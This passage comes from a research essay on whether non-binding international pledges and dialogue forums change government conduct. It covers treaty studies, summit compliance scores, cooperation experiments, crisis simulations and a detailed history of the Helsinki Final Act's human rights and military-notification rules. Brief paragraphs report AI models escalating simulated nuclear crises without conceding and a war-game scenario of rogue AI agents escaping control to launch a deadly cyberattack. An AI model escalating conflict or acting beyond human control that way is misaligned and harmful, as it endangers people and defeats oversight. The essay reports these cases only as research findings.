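The team's result on timing is more directly relevant to dialogue. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signature found larger effects than those that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman takes this as a sign that treaties work through socialisation, as officials and campaigners absorb new expectations during negotiations. Since signature alone does not usually bind a state to carry out the treaty, a non-binding forum might produce much of the same effect.

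But von Stein's findings suggest another explanation. If governments change their behavior before they sign, a researcher who measures from signature will capture part of the change, while one who measures from ratification will treat the changed behavior as the baseline. The same pattern would then appear even if the negotiations had persuaded nobody.

The review also linked some treaties to harm. After states joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, researchers recorded worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed for the diplomatic credit, knowing that breaches would have few consequences for them. The estimate is shaky, though, because nearly every state belongs to the convention, leaving few for comparison. Chilton and Posner warn that human rights research can also err in the other direction,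 because features of the data can make an ineffective treaty look effective. They illustrate this by comparing ratifications of the Convention against Torture with a measure of state repression from 1950 to 2010. Two series that each trend in one direction for decades will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties with more than two parties, so their review leaves out all non-binding pledges and the bilateral agreements through which rivals have most often limited weapons.

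### Leaders' pledges and voluntary codes

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto produces the longest-running scores of how well major governments keep their non-binding promises to each other. It selects commitments from each summit of the G7, a club of large democracies, and checks before the next summit what each member has done about them. The university also scores the G20, a broader group that includes China. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for inaction or for acting against the pledge. The researchers convert the average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The long-run averages are roughly three quarters for the G7 and about 70 per cent for the G20.

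Those figures are easy to misread. A government that made only partial progress on every pledge would score 50 per cent. A government could also score 80 per cent without the summit changing anything it did. Suppose it makes ten pledges, eight of which describe programmes it has already funded, then carries out those eight and ignores the two that would have required something new. Its average is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, which converts to 80 per cent.

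A 2002 weapons pledge is an example of such padding. The G8 (the G7 plus Russia) promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy dangerous weapons and materials, mainly in Russia. The United States promised half, which largely continued its existing spending on such work. Several other members had spent much less before, so a dollar from them is better evidence of changed behavior than a dollar from the United States, but a compliance score treats both alike.

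The Toronto researchers have also looked at which features of a pledge go with higher scores, such as a deadline, a role for an international organisation or a meeting of the responsible ministers. Selection may affect these results too, because officials find it easier to set a deadline for a project that is already under way. An older study by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels of the summits from 1975 to 1989 found that governments delivered about a third of what they had promised on economic policy, with trade and energy well above the average. Compliance on trade was therefore relatively high for both loose summit pledges and treaties, which suggests that the subject matters at least as much as the legal form.

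Interviews are a rougher but more direct test than compliance scores, whose main flaw is that they don't show cause. Researchers can ask officials what an agreement changed. The World Health Organization's voluntary code of 2010 asks governments to avoid recruiting health workers from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports interviews in four rich countries four years later. Most of those interviewed knew of no significant change in policy or regulation resulting directly from the code, and an earlier round after eleven months had found much the same. The researchers point to a lack of incentives, institutions to promote compliance, and strong groups campaigning for the code. Four countries are a small sample, and officials may overlook slow changes in attitude.

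Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal have collected data on the clubs that make many of these promises. They have identified more than 200 informal intergovernmental organisations, which they define as groups of states that meet regularly and have a recognised membership but no treaty or independent secretariat. The G7 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both fit the definition. Security clubs are common, presumably because governments guard their freedom of action most closely on security. The count shows that states value such bodies, but not that members behave differently because of them.

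### Ambitious promises about pollution

Environmental researchers have found more evidence that non-binding commitments can change what governments do. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff collected fourteen case studies in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998). In these cases, governments usually complied with binding rules, often because the rules demanded little. Non-binding commitments were sometimes more ambitious and more influential, especially when governments were unsure how they would meet a target and did not want to risk breaking the law.

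The North Sea is the standard example. Binding conventions from the 1970s had made slow progress, but in 1987 ministers meeting in London made a non-binding promise to cut the flow of nutrients into vulnerable waters by about half between 1985 and 1995. Governments then brought the target into the work of the treaty bodies, and in 1991 the European Community passed a binding directive on urban waste water. Most countries met the target for phosphorus, which they could cut by changing detergents and improving sewage works, but most missed it for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms. The promise seems to have worked where countries could afford the change, but not where a powerful domestic group would have had to give something up.

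Even the success with phosphorus had several possible causes. The London promise probably sped up the change by giving officials a target and a deadline, but other pressures contributed a great deal. In 1988 a toxic algal bloom and the deaths of thousands of seals alarmed the public around the North Sea, and the later directive added legal pressure.

Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad compared non-binding and binding environmental rules in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006). They found that governments agreed on ambitious goals more easily when the goals were non-binding, mainly because they could choose more freely who took part and which industries to cover. Such goals could also put pressure on reluctant states in later talks on binding rules. Binding rules were still implemented better, partly because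 governments prepared them more thoroughly. But some of that advantage came from inspection and review, which states can also include in non-binding agreements. These conclusions rest on a small number of comparisons, largely among wealthy European democracies with active environmental movements.

### From trade and pollution to weapons

Trade and pollution are easy to observe because customs offices record imports and any laboratory can measure phosphorus in a river. But a government can hide a weapons programme for years, so the success of trade agreements is a poor guide to promises that nobody can check.

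Trade rules also have defenders at home, because exporters who lose a foreign market will complain to a minister at once. Few firms or voters lose anything immediately when their own army breaks a promise of restraint. Cleaning up sewage does not make a country easier to attack, but giving up a weapon might, so governments that fear a rival's advantage may refuse to make the same kind of loose, ambitious promise about a weapon, or may sign it and wait.

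The environmental results should carry over better to dangers that rivals share and neither gains by neglecting, such as theft of nuclear material or laboratory accidents. Specific targets with dates and regular reviews could help officials address these dangers, as they did in the North Sea. For limits on the size or power of a state's own arsenal, the evidence on the NPT is more relevant, but it comes from a binding treaty with inspectors.

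Larger datasets will not easily settle the question, because there are so few pairs of armed rivals. Suppose a regular forum halves the yearly risk of a dangerous incident between two rivals, from 20 to 10 per cent. If researchers compared ten pairs with a forum to ten pairs without one over ten years, they would expect about 10 incidents in the first group and 20 in the second. Ordinary statistical tests would detect that difference only about half the time. With five pairs in each group, they would miss it about 70 per cent of the time. If a study that small finds no significant effect, that is weak evidence that the forum failed.

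## Experiments on promises, talk and public pressure

Experiments largely avoid the selection effect that complicates the statistical studies. Their main weakness is that results from volunteers playing games for a few dollars, or from voters reading about hypothetical crises, may not carry over to governments.

### Talking before a dilemma

Since the late 1950s, psychologists and economists have run prisoner's dilemmas and similar games for small sums of money, letting some groups talk and keeping others silent. Nobody enforces the promises players make. In 1995, David Sally pooled more than 100 of these experiments and found that talking raised the rate of cooperation by 40 percentage points or more.

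*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communicating raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which would put the average person above about 68 per cent of those who could not communicate. Talking once before a repeated game raised cooperation about as much as talking during it.

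Talk compares well with enforcement in these games. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, which pooled 187 estimates, found an average effect of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, so the ranking is unreliable, and a laboratory fine is a weak stand-in for trade sanctions. *Institutions and cooperation*, a newer and much larger analysis covering six decades of research, found that sanctions and communication raise cooperation most. It also found that cooperation was higher when conflicts of interest were milder.

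He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 points. They attributed about 74 per cent of the gain, or some 41 points, to players judging how cooperative their partner was and acting on that judgement. Players in the experiment made their own decisions, but delegates to a forum usually don't decide what their state does, so judging a delegate correctly may reveal little about the army or the laboratory at home.

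Governments also act as groups, and Chester Insko and other psychologists have repeatedly found that groups tend to compete harder than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma. Balliet and Van Lange (2012) pooled studies of trust and found that it predicted cooperation less well between groups than between individuals. The laboratory averages therefore probably overstate what a meeting between two governments would achieve.

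### Promises that nobody can check

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a two-player trust game. The first player could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust the second. The second player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who trusted and got nothing could not tell betrayal from bad luck. A second player who cared only about money would always take the $14.

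In some sessions, the second player could send a handwritten message before play began. In another version, staying out paid each player $7, which made trust less attractive. Participants earned an average of $16 for a session of about an hour.

| Payoff for staying out | Second player cooperated, no messages | Second player cooperated, with messages | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
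|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 44% | 67% | 20% | 50% |
| $7 | 25% | 49% | 8% | 31% |

The messages also raised first players' expectations of cooperation. In the $5 version, trusting the second player paid off on average if the chance of cooperation was above 50 per cent. First players' average guess of that chance rose from 41 to 59 per cent when their partners could write to them. Talk is supposed to change expectations in this way in an assurance problem, but here it also changed the conduct of people who stood to gain by cheating.

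Second players who wrote a promise cooperated 79 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those who had the chance to promise but didn't. This gap could be a selection effect, if honest people are readier to promise. In that case, players who chose not to promise should have cooperated less often than players who had no chance to write. But with the two versions of the experiment combined, the rates were almost the same, at 33 and 34 per cent, so the promises themselves probably caused most of the difference. The samples are small, though, and this comparison gives opposite results in the two versions when they are taken separately.

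Two variations are relevant to the wording of diplomatic texts. When the first player sent the message, the second player did not cooperate more often (39 per cent, against 44 per cent without messages). Asking for restraint therefore had no measurable effect, and the offer had to come from the player who could cheat. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2008), the second player could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and cooperation was about the same as without messages. Stock wording that every government copies into its statement may be similarly weak, although a communiqué negotiated over months is not quite the same as a ready-made promise.

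Charness and Dufwenberg attribute their results to the guilt people feel at letting down someone who expects them to cooperate. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of promises from that of expectations and concluded that people also value keeping their word for its own sake. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the original experiment under a double-blind procedure, to rule out concern for what an outside observer would think, and found statistically indistinguishable results. Individuals often keep unenforceable promises even when nobody can expose them. It is less clear whether a ministry does, since the official who made the promise may have left, and the successor may feel loyal mainly to colleagues who want the weapon.

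### Voters and broken pledges

Guilt matters less if leaders fear punishment at home. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested whether the public punishes broken threats, using experiments in opinion surveys. Some respondents read that the president stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others that the president threatened to intervene but did not. The second group disapproved more, although the outcome was the same. These penalties, which researchers call audience costs, appeared under a wide range of conditions.

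The president's threat was only a public statement, so voters can punish a leader for breaking a commitment that has no legal force. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) compared a president who backed down from a threat with one who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Both lost support, but the president who broke the promise to stay out lost less. A promise not to build or use a dangerous weapon is more like that promise than like a threat to fight.

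The size of the penalty also matters. Trager objects in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz showed audience costs exist but did not compare them with the political damage of going to war. Trager's team therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. The same objection applies to promises of restraint. In the theory section's prisoner's dilemma, racing was still the better choice when the penalty was smaller than 1, and no one has a good way to convert a drop in approval to that scale.

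It is harder to tell how much making a promise legally binding adds to its effect. Geoffrey Wallace found in 2013 that Americans were less supportive of torture when they read about their country's international commitments against it. But comparing a treaty with no commitment cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of the promise. To do that, researchers need to show two groups the same promise and tell only one that it is binding. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz came closer to testing a non-binding pledge by studying the Paris Agreement on climate change, a binding treaty whose national emissions targets are not binding. In their experiments, foreign criticism made Americans more favourable to compliance, though the effect had limits.

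Opinions about a rule do not always affect conduct. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed firms around the world that set up companies for clients, posing as customers who wanted to remain anonymous. Some of the emails mentioned the non-binding international standard that calls for proof of identity. Mentioning it did not make firms noticeably more likely to ask for documents. These were private firms rather than states, but unlike survey respondents, they faced a real temptation to ignore the standard to make a sale.

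Researchers know most about American opinion. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* alone published 27 articles with survey experiments on the US public between 2020 and 2024, according to *Bringing the Public Back In*. In China, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. Chinese leaders may therefore lose public approval by breaking their word. But these experiments also concerned threats in territorial disputes, where nationalism and consistency both favor following through. Nationalism might instead make it popular to break a promise of restraint.

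Citizens also need to learn of the breach. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs implicitly require a free press, because otherwise the public has no reliable source of information on whether its leader's foreign policy succeeded or failed. On that view, a secret Chinese military AI project would carry little domestic risk for Beijing. A secret American project would carry less domestic risk for Washington than a public one, but leaks and congressional hearings make discovery more likely than in China.

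A few experiments have studied decision makers themselves. In 2020, Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it. In 2022, Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that the two groups usually react in similar ways. This makes experiments on students and voters more useful than their critics suggest. However, politicians give up nothing when they answer a questionnaire, and legislators seldom run weapons programmes.

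### Workshops between hostile groups

A workshop resembles a dialogue forum more closely than a game does, because people from two hostile sides spend days together. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage 2005) studied a four-day workshop that brought together members of different ethnic groups in Sri Lanka during the civil war between the government and Tamil separatists. A year later, participants still showed more empathy for the other ethnic group than two control groups did, and they donated more money to help its poor children. One control group was made up of people whom organisers had nominated but who had not attended.

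Comparing participants with the nominated group is fairer than comparing them with the general public, but the researchers did not assign people at random. Donating is a form of conduct, though a cheap one. The study did not measure whether participants voted differently, opposed the war or influenced anyone in power. The war continued until 2009.

Later randomised work has been less encouraging. USIP reported that a reconciliation programme tested in a randomised field experiment at the University of Colombo, also in Sri Lanka, may have had limited impact on attitudes. The programme was short, and selection bias remained a risk. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers to all-Christian teams or teams with Muslim players. Those on mixed teams treated Muslims within the league better, and many still trained with Muslims six months later, but they were not much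 more likely to attend a mixed social event or visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul. Delegates who come to trust one another may likewise remain just as suspicious of the other government.

In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned junior ministers in Pakistan to one of three kinds of empathy training or to a workshop on macroeconomics. The training consisted of short lectures, writing exercises and live online sessions. Ministers taught about the usefulness of empathy later volunteered more in poor schools and were better at seeing the other side's view in strategic games. The trial did not set ministers against a rival state, but it does show that a modest programme can change what officials do.

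### Officials in simulated crises

Simulations put experienced people into situations closer to the ones an AI incident channel would face. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial dialogue in which participants role-played a case where an algorithm failure caused one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. They soon agreed that in a tense moment "nobody's going to believe either side" if it claimed an accident. According to a former senior US official who took part, this persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough. The group then worked on standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents afterwards.

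That account comes from one anonymous participant, but it fits the theory of cheap talk. A telephone line can carry the claim quickly without making it more believable. Hard-to-fake test records that both sides agreed on beforehand might make it more believable.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for war, whereas responding to a rogue AI required rapid cooperation with China, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. Players in all four runs said a back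 channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help.

This shows that informed people want such a channel, but not that one would work, because no run included one and all the players were on the American side. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated crisis with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all. They also found international negotiations too slow to help once the attacks had started. Officials following a notification rule that leaves "incident" undefined could lose time in the same way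 before notifying anyone.

A proper test would split each group into teams playing Washington and Beijing, randomly give some groups a hotline, and compare how often the groups escalated. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues showed that this kind of research is feasible by varying cyber capabilities in a crisis game that 580 people played between 2018 and 2020. But if 60 per cent of groups escalated without a hotline and 40 per cent with one, researchers would need roughly 95 games of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With ten players a game, that is about 1,900 people, few of whom could be senior officials.

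Simulations with AI models cost less than experiments with people, but the models' behaviour may be a poor guide to that of officials. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No model chose to make a concession; the most any of them did was to become less aggressive. On an escalation scale where 950 stood for a final nuclear warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a median peak of 175 in open-ended crises and 900 when it faced a deadline. If people under pressure behave at all similarly, a hotline might help most by giving them more time. Researchers could test that with human players by varying both the deadline and the hotline.

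## The Helsinki process: human rights and military notification, 1975 to today

The Helsinki Final Act is a longer and harsher test than any simulation, because real governments have had to decide for half a century whether to honor it. Leaders signed it on 1 August 1975 at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which became the OSCE in 1995. The text is non-binding, and no parliament ratified it (Mutz 2016, *The CSCE up to the End of the Cold War*).

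Diplomats sorted the contents of the Helsinki Final Act into three "baskets": security, economic co-operation, and humanitarian matters. Two of its promises can be treated almost as separate experiments. Moscow did not intend to keep its promise on human rights, while the promise to announce large military exercises required little of it.

### What Moscow wanted

The Soviet Union had been proposing a European security conference since 1954, mainly to win acceptance of the borders left by the Second World War. Fry (1993), in *The Helsinki Process*, adds that Moscow also hoped to gain influence in Western Europe and to keep Eastern Europe's growing contacts with the West inside a framework it could control. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, cared more about arms talks and was ready to trade away a strong American position at the conference. West European governments were more interested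 in the conference, and saw before Washington did that freer movement of people and information might weaken the barriers dividing the continent.

The Soviet government already had most of what it wanted on frontiers, because West Germany had accepted them in binding treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970. The Final Act repeated that frontiers were inviolable but allowed states to change them peacefully and by agreement. In exchange, the Soviet government accepted a principle on respect for human rights and promises about family visits, marriages across borders and the working conditions of journalists. It also agreed to publish the whole text at home, and Soviet newspapers printed it.

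The Helsinki Final Act took nearly three years of talks, including 2,341 official sessions in Geneva, although governments often choose non-binding texts because they are quick to make. Soviet leaders also knew what they were conceding. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had grave doubts about the humanitarian promises. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that Moscow would remain master in its own house.

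If Dobrynin remembered correctly, the leaders signed expecting to ignore the human rights provisions, so a selection effect cannot explain any later improvement in human rights. Something must have changed after 1975, either because of the forum or for other reasons.

### Monitors and arrests

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They gathered testimony from prisoners' families, religious believers and people refused permission to emigrate, compared it with the promises in the Final Act, and sent reports to the governments that had signed. Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. No Soviet court would have heard a claim based on the Final Act, but foreign governments could now cite the Soviet signature on it when they asked about a prisoner.

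In January 1977, about 240 people in Czechoslovakia, including the playwright Václav Havel, signed a manifesto called Charter 77. They cited the Final Act and two United Nations human rights covenants that had become binding on Czechoslovakia the year before. The Charter is therefore a poor test of what a non-binding text can achieve alone. The government ignored the binding covenants as readily as the Final Act, dismissing signatories from their jobs and later imprisoning Havel.

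The dissidents also needed help abroad. In 1976 the US Congress created a commission to monitor compliance. In 1978 the publisher Robert Bernstein and others founded Helsinki Watch in New York. It publicised the monitors' cases, lobbied Western delegations and later grew into Human Rights Watch.

The Soviet authorities responded by arresting the monitors. Police detained Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Hansard (1982), the British parliamentary record, reports further arrests and a marked drop in the number of Jews, Armenians and ethnic Germans whom Moscow allowed to leave. In a review of compliance later that year, NATO (1982) found that only a few Soviet activists were still free. The Moscow group disbanded in September 1982, when three members remained free.

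In its first seven years, the Helsinki Final Act emboldened some citizens and changed what foreigners knew, while the Soviet state became more repressive. It may have put the monitors in more danger, since the police could read their names on every report.

Emigration is the nearest thing to a yearly measure of Soviet conduct. By the usual estimates, about 13,000 Jews left in 1975, 51,000 in 1979, fewer than 1,000 in 1986 and more than 70,000 in 1989. Emigration rose when Moscow wanted American agreement on arms and trade, collapsed along with relations after the invasion of Afghanistan, and recovered after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The text of the Final Act did not change in these years, and emigration followed relations with Washington much more closely than the date of signing.

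### Meetings that kept the subject alive

The signatories had set a time and place for only one further meeting. The CSCE might have ended after it, but enough governments wanted to continue, for different reasons, that the meetings became a series.

At Belgrade in 1977–78, American delegates raised individual cases while Soviet delegates protested against interference in their internal affairs. They agreed on little beyond holding another meeting. That meeting, in Madrid, lasted from November 1980 to September 1983 and survived only because diplomats adjourned it for nine months after Poland imposed martial law. Expert meetings on human rights in Ottawa in 1985 and on human contacts in Bern in 1986 ended without even a joint communiqué.

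The talks lasted because each side could withhold something the other wanted. The Soviet bloc wanted a conference on military security in Europe, and Western governments would not agree to one without progress on human rights. This link delayed agreement on both subjects, and the State Department was still reporting no substantive agreement in its fourteenth semi-annual review, according to JTA's *Reagan Submits Helsinki Report*. The Madrid meeting finally approved the military conference, along with further promises on human rights. Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, argues that the prospect of that conference kept the process alive after martial law in Poland.

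By the third meeting, in Vienna from 1986 to 1989, Gorbachev was in power and wanted to host a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments would agree only if the Soviet human rights record improved. Over those years the Soviet government released most of its known political prisoners, stopped jamming foreign broadcasts and let many more people emigrate. The Vienna document had fifteen clauses on religious freedom alone. At the Moscow conference in October 1991, the participants declared "categorically and irrevocably" that human rights promises were the legitimate concern of all of them.

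### Did Helsinki help to end the Cold War?

Daniel Thomas, in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the human rights promises gave scattered dissidents a common cause, forced Western governments to keep raising the subject, and weakened communist elites' confidence in their right to rule. Sarah Snyder (2011), in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, traces the network linking monitors, Western campaigners and sympathetic diplomats, and concludes that this network helped convince Gorbachev's government that it could not have good relations with the West without treating its citizens better. Michael Cotey Morgan (2018), in *The Final Act*, gives more weight to the negotiators, arguing that both blocs went to Helsinki seeking legitimacy, that Western diplomats won the argument over what a legitimate European order should look like, and that Gorbachev later adopted much of their answer.

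Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), point instead to material decline. Soviet growth had slowed, the army and the allies took a large share of output, and isolation from Western firms was becoming more expensive, so any Soviet leader would have felt pressure to retreat. Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), argues that there was little organised opposition outside Poland and that indebted communist establishments collapsed from within. Other scholars stress Gorbachev's choices, since a different leader might have responded to the same decline with more repression.

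Comparing countries weakens the strongest claims for Helsinki's influence. Albania refused to join the CSCE until 1991, so its citizens could not cite their government's signature, yet its communist rulers conceded multi-party politics in December 1990 and lost power in 1992. Romania had signed but had almost no organised monitors, yet its regime fell in the same winter as Czechoslovakia's. Poland had by far the largest opposition, the trade union Solidarity, but it grew out of strikes over prices and wages.

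In the Final Act's economic basket, the same governments also promised more trade, but the share of the Soviet bloc's foreign trade that it did with Western industrial countries fell from almost a third in 1975 to under a fifth in 1988. Mutz blames growing Eastern debts, Western export controls and a mismatch between what the two sides had to sell (industrial products in the West, raw materials in the East). Signing the Final Act did not produce co-operation by itself.

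But while the economic explanation accounts for why Moscow needed Western goodwill in the late 1980s, it does much less to explain why Moscow sought that goodwill by freeing prisoners and letting people emigrate, when it could have offered only cuts in weapons. Monitors and Western delegations had been demanding prisoner releases and freer emigration since 1977. *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (Bond, 2025) finds that the first ten years of review meetings were unproductive and that the Soviet Union began to take its commitments seriously only when Gorbachev came to power. Most likely, decline and a new leader made Moscow willing to make concessions, and the forum had by then settled what the West would ask for. That is a real effect, though a smaller one than bringing down communism. The preface to the anniversary issue of the SHR Monitor, a journal on European security, calls it an oversimplification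 to credit Helsinki with that.

### Announcing exercises, 1975–1986

Large exercises frighten neighbours because troops assembled to train are also ready to attack. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had used them as cover before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Under the Final Act, a state holding an exercise of more than 25,000 troops had to tell the other signatories at least 21 days ahead. The Soviet Union had to do so only for exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Inviting observers and announcing smaller exercises or troop movements were optional.

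Moscow had bargained over even this commitment. According to the US State Department's *Background Paper on Soviet CBM Policy* (1977), the Soviet Union responded to a proposal for 60 days' notice by suggesting five. Soviet officers suspected a Western scheme to gather intelligence, and their political leaders settled the matter without them in the last days of the talks. The officers then seem to have delayed for months.

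On Sunday 4 January 1976 the Soviet defence ministry called in foreign military attachés to give exactly 21 days' notice of an exercise named Kavkaz, with "about 25,000 troops". It invited observers from five countries in the region, treated them courteously and showed them little of military interest. The American analysts suspected that Kavkaz was well below the notification threshold and that Moscow had announced it mainly to improve its record. They inferred their account of disputes within Moscow from Soviet newspapers and diplomatic contacts. If they were right, Soviet conduct had reached only the third rung of the ladder set out earlier, where an office does the paperwork and the army trains as before. They also saw no sign that Moscow had ever considered hiding its major exercises, so it may have promised little that it would not have done anyway.

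American officials also looked for ways round the rule. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret documents, found cables in which they proposed calling Reforger, the yearly transfer of US troops to Germany, a "movement" and not a "manoeuvre". Notice of movements was optional, so the US would not have had to announce it. The blog suggests that the US may still have taken this position in 1983, but the cables for that year were not yet public.

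Blackwill and Legro (1989), in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, counted the exercises each alliance announced. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, gives totals for all signatories in an article for the OSCE.

| Exercises announced | Large (the 25,000-troop rule) | Smaller, announced voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members, 1975–85 | 33 | 36 |
| Warsaw Pact members, 1975–85 | 24 | 4 |
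| All signatories, 1975–86 | 72 (foreign observers attended 47) | 53 (foreign observers attended 19) |

The two alliances together announced 57 large exercises, and neutral countries and the extra year presumably account for most of the other 15. The alliances' records look fairly similar on the one firm duty, but where notification was optional, NATO members announced nine times as many exercises as Warsaw Pact members. This suggests that the Final Act did little to make secretive armies more open than it required.

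The notices also became less detailed when relations worsened. In one of its regular reviews of compliance, NATO (1980) complained that two Eastern exercises of roughly 30,000 and 40,000 troops had come with vague details and no invitations to observers, and that one notice did not even give exact dates. The Soviet exercise Zapad 81 took place in September 1981, while Moscow was pressing Poland's leaders to suppress Solidarity. According to the British government in Hansard, Moscow announced it only in the most general terms. Darilek, in *East–West Confidence-Building*, describes Soviet exercises near the Polish border that year as an obvious attempt at intimidation, a use of military force that supporters of the rule had hoped it would discourage.

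President Reagan (1984) told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the Final Act. The Warsaw Pact nevertheless continued to give notice of military exercises. It announced Shield 82 the required 21 days ahead, but withheld details that would have helped neighbouring states.

The rule also did not cover Able Archer, the exercise that caused the most famous scare. In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officials may have mistaken this for preparation for a real attack, though historians disagree about how alarmed they were. The rule's threshold was a number of troops, so it did not apply to a command-post exercise like Able Archer, in which headquarters practise decisions and few soldiers take the field.

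### Inspections that nobody could refuse

The military conference agreed on at Madrid opened in Stockholm in January 1984, when the other East–West arms talks had stopped. Kosaka credits it with helping to calm the crisis, because the American and Soviet foreign ministers met there, and Dobrynin recalled that the meeting brought some optimism. Yet the delegates made little progress for two and a half years. In August 1986 Gorbachev sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, to Stockholm to accept inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had long treated as spying. The delegates finished the text in September.

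The Stockholm Document was still not a treaty, but its rules left governments far less discretion. After the Cold War, governments tightened those rules again in a series of texts called the Vienna Document.

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
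| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check reported data |
| Exercises called without warning | Notice as early as possible | Notice when they begin | Notice when they begin |

Under the Stockholm rules, a state had to answer a request for inspection within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. The inspectors then had up to 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air. States also had to publish a calendar of the next year's exercises and could not hold one of more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it. Troops arriving from outside Europe now counted, so the United States could no longer leave Reforger unannounced by calling it a movement. Moscow,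 however, did not have to announce its twice-yearly rotation of some 125,000 conscripts, because they did not travel as organised units.

Warsaw Pact compliance improved immediately. Mutz reports that in the first year Warsaw Pact countries invited Western observers more often than in the previous decade. The Pact announced 36 exercises in 1987 and 1988, compared with 28 in more than ten years under the Final Act. NATO announced 30 in the same two years.

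Most of that jump came from the lower threshold. The Pact's yearly rate rose about sevenfold, while NATO's rose only a little more than twofold, probably because NATO had already been voluntarily announcing many exercises of that size. Blackwill and Legro add that Moscow may have padded its figures to advertise its new openness. They also note that a Soviet division of at most 12,500 men could still train unannounced just below the new limit.

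Exercises were also shrinking for other reasons. West Germans had lost patience with damaged fields and low-flying aircraft, especially after the air-show disaster at Ramstein in 1988, and Gorbachev had made the Soviet threat look smaller. The West German army planned to cut its exercises of brigade size or larger from 21 in 1987 to fewer than ten in 1990, a fall that should not be credited to the Stockholm rules.

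The inspections are better evidence of behavioural change, because a secretive state opened its territory to its main rival. But they do not show that the forum caused the change. The West had been making the same proposals since 1984, and Moscow accepted them only after its leadership had changed. Kosaka argues that the agreement helped lead to inspections in binding arms treaties, beginning with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the same Soviet leaders took both decisions within about 15 months, so they might well have accepted the missile inspections without Stockholm. The conference contributed a worked-out text, which Gorbachev could accept in weeks instead of starting a new negotiation.

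### Why openness did not produce trust

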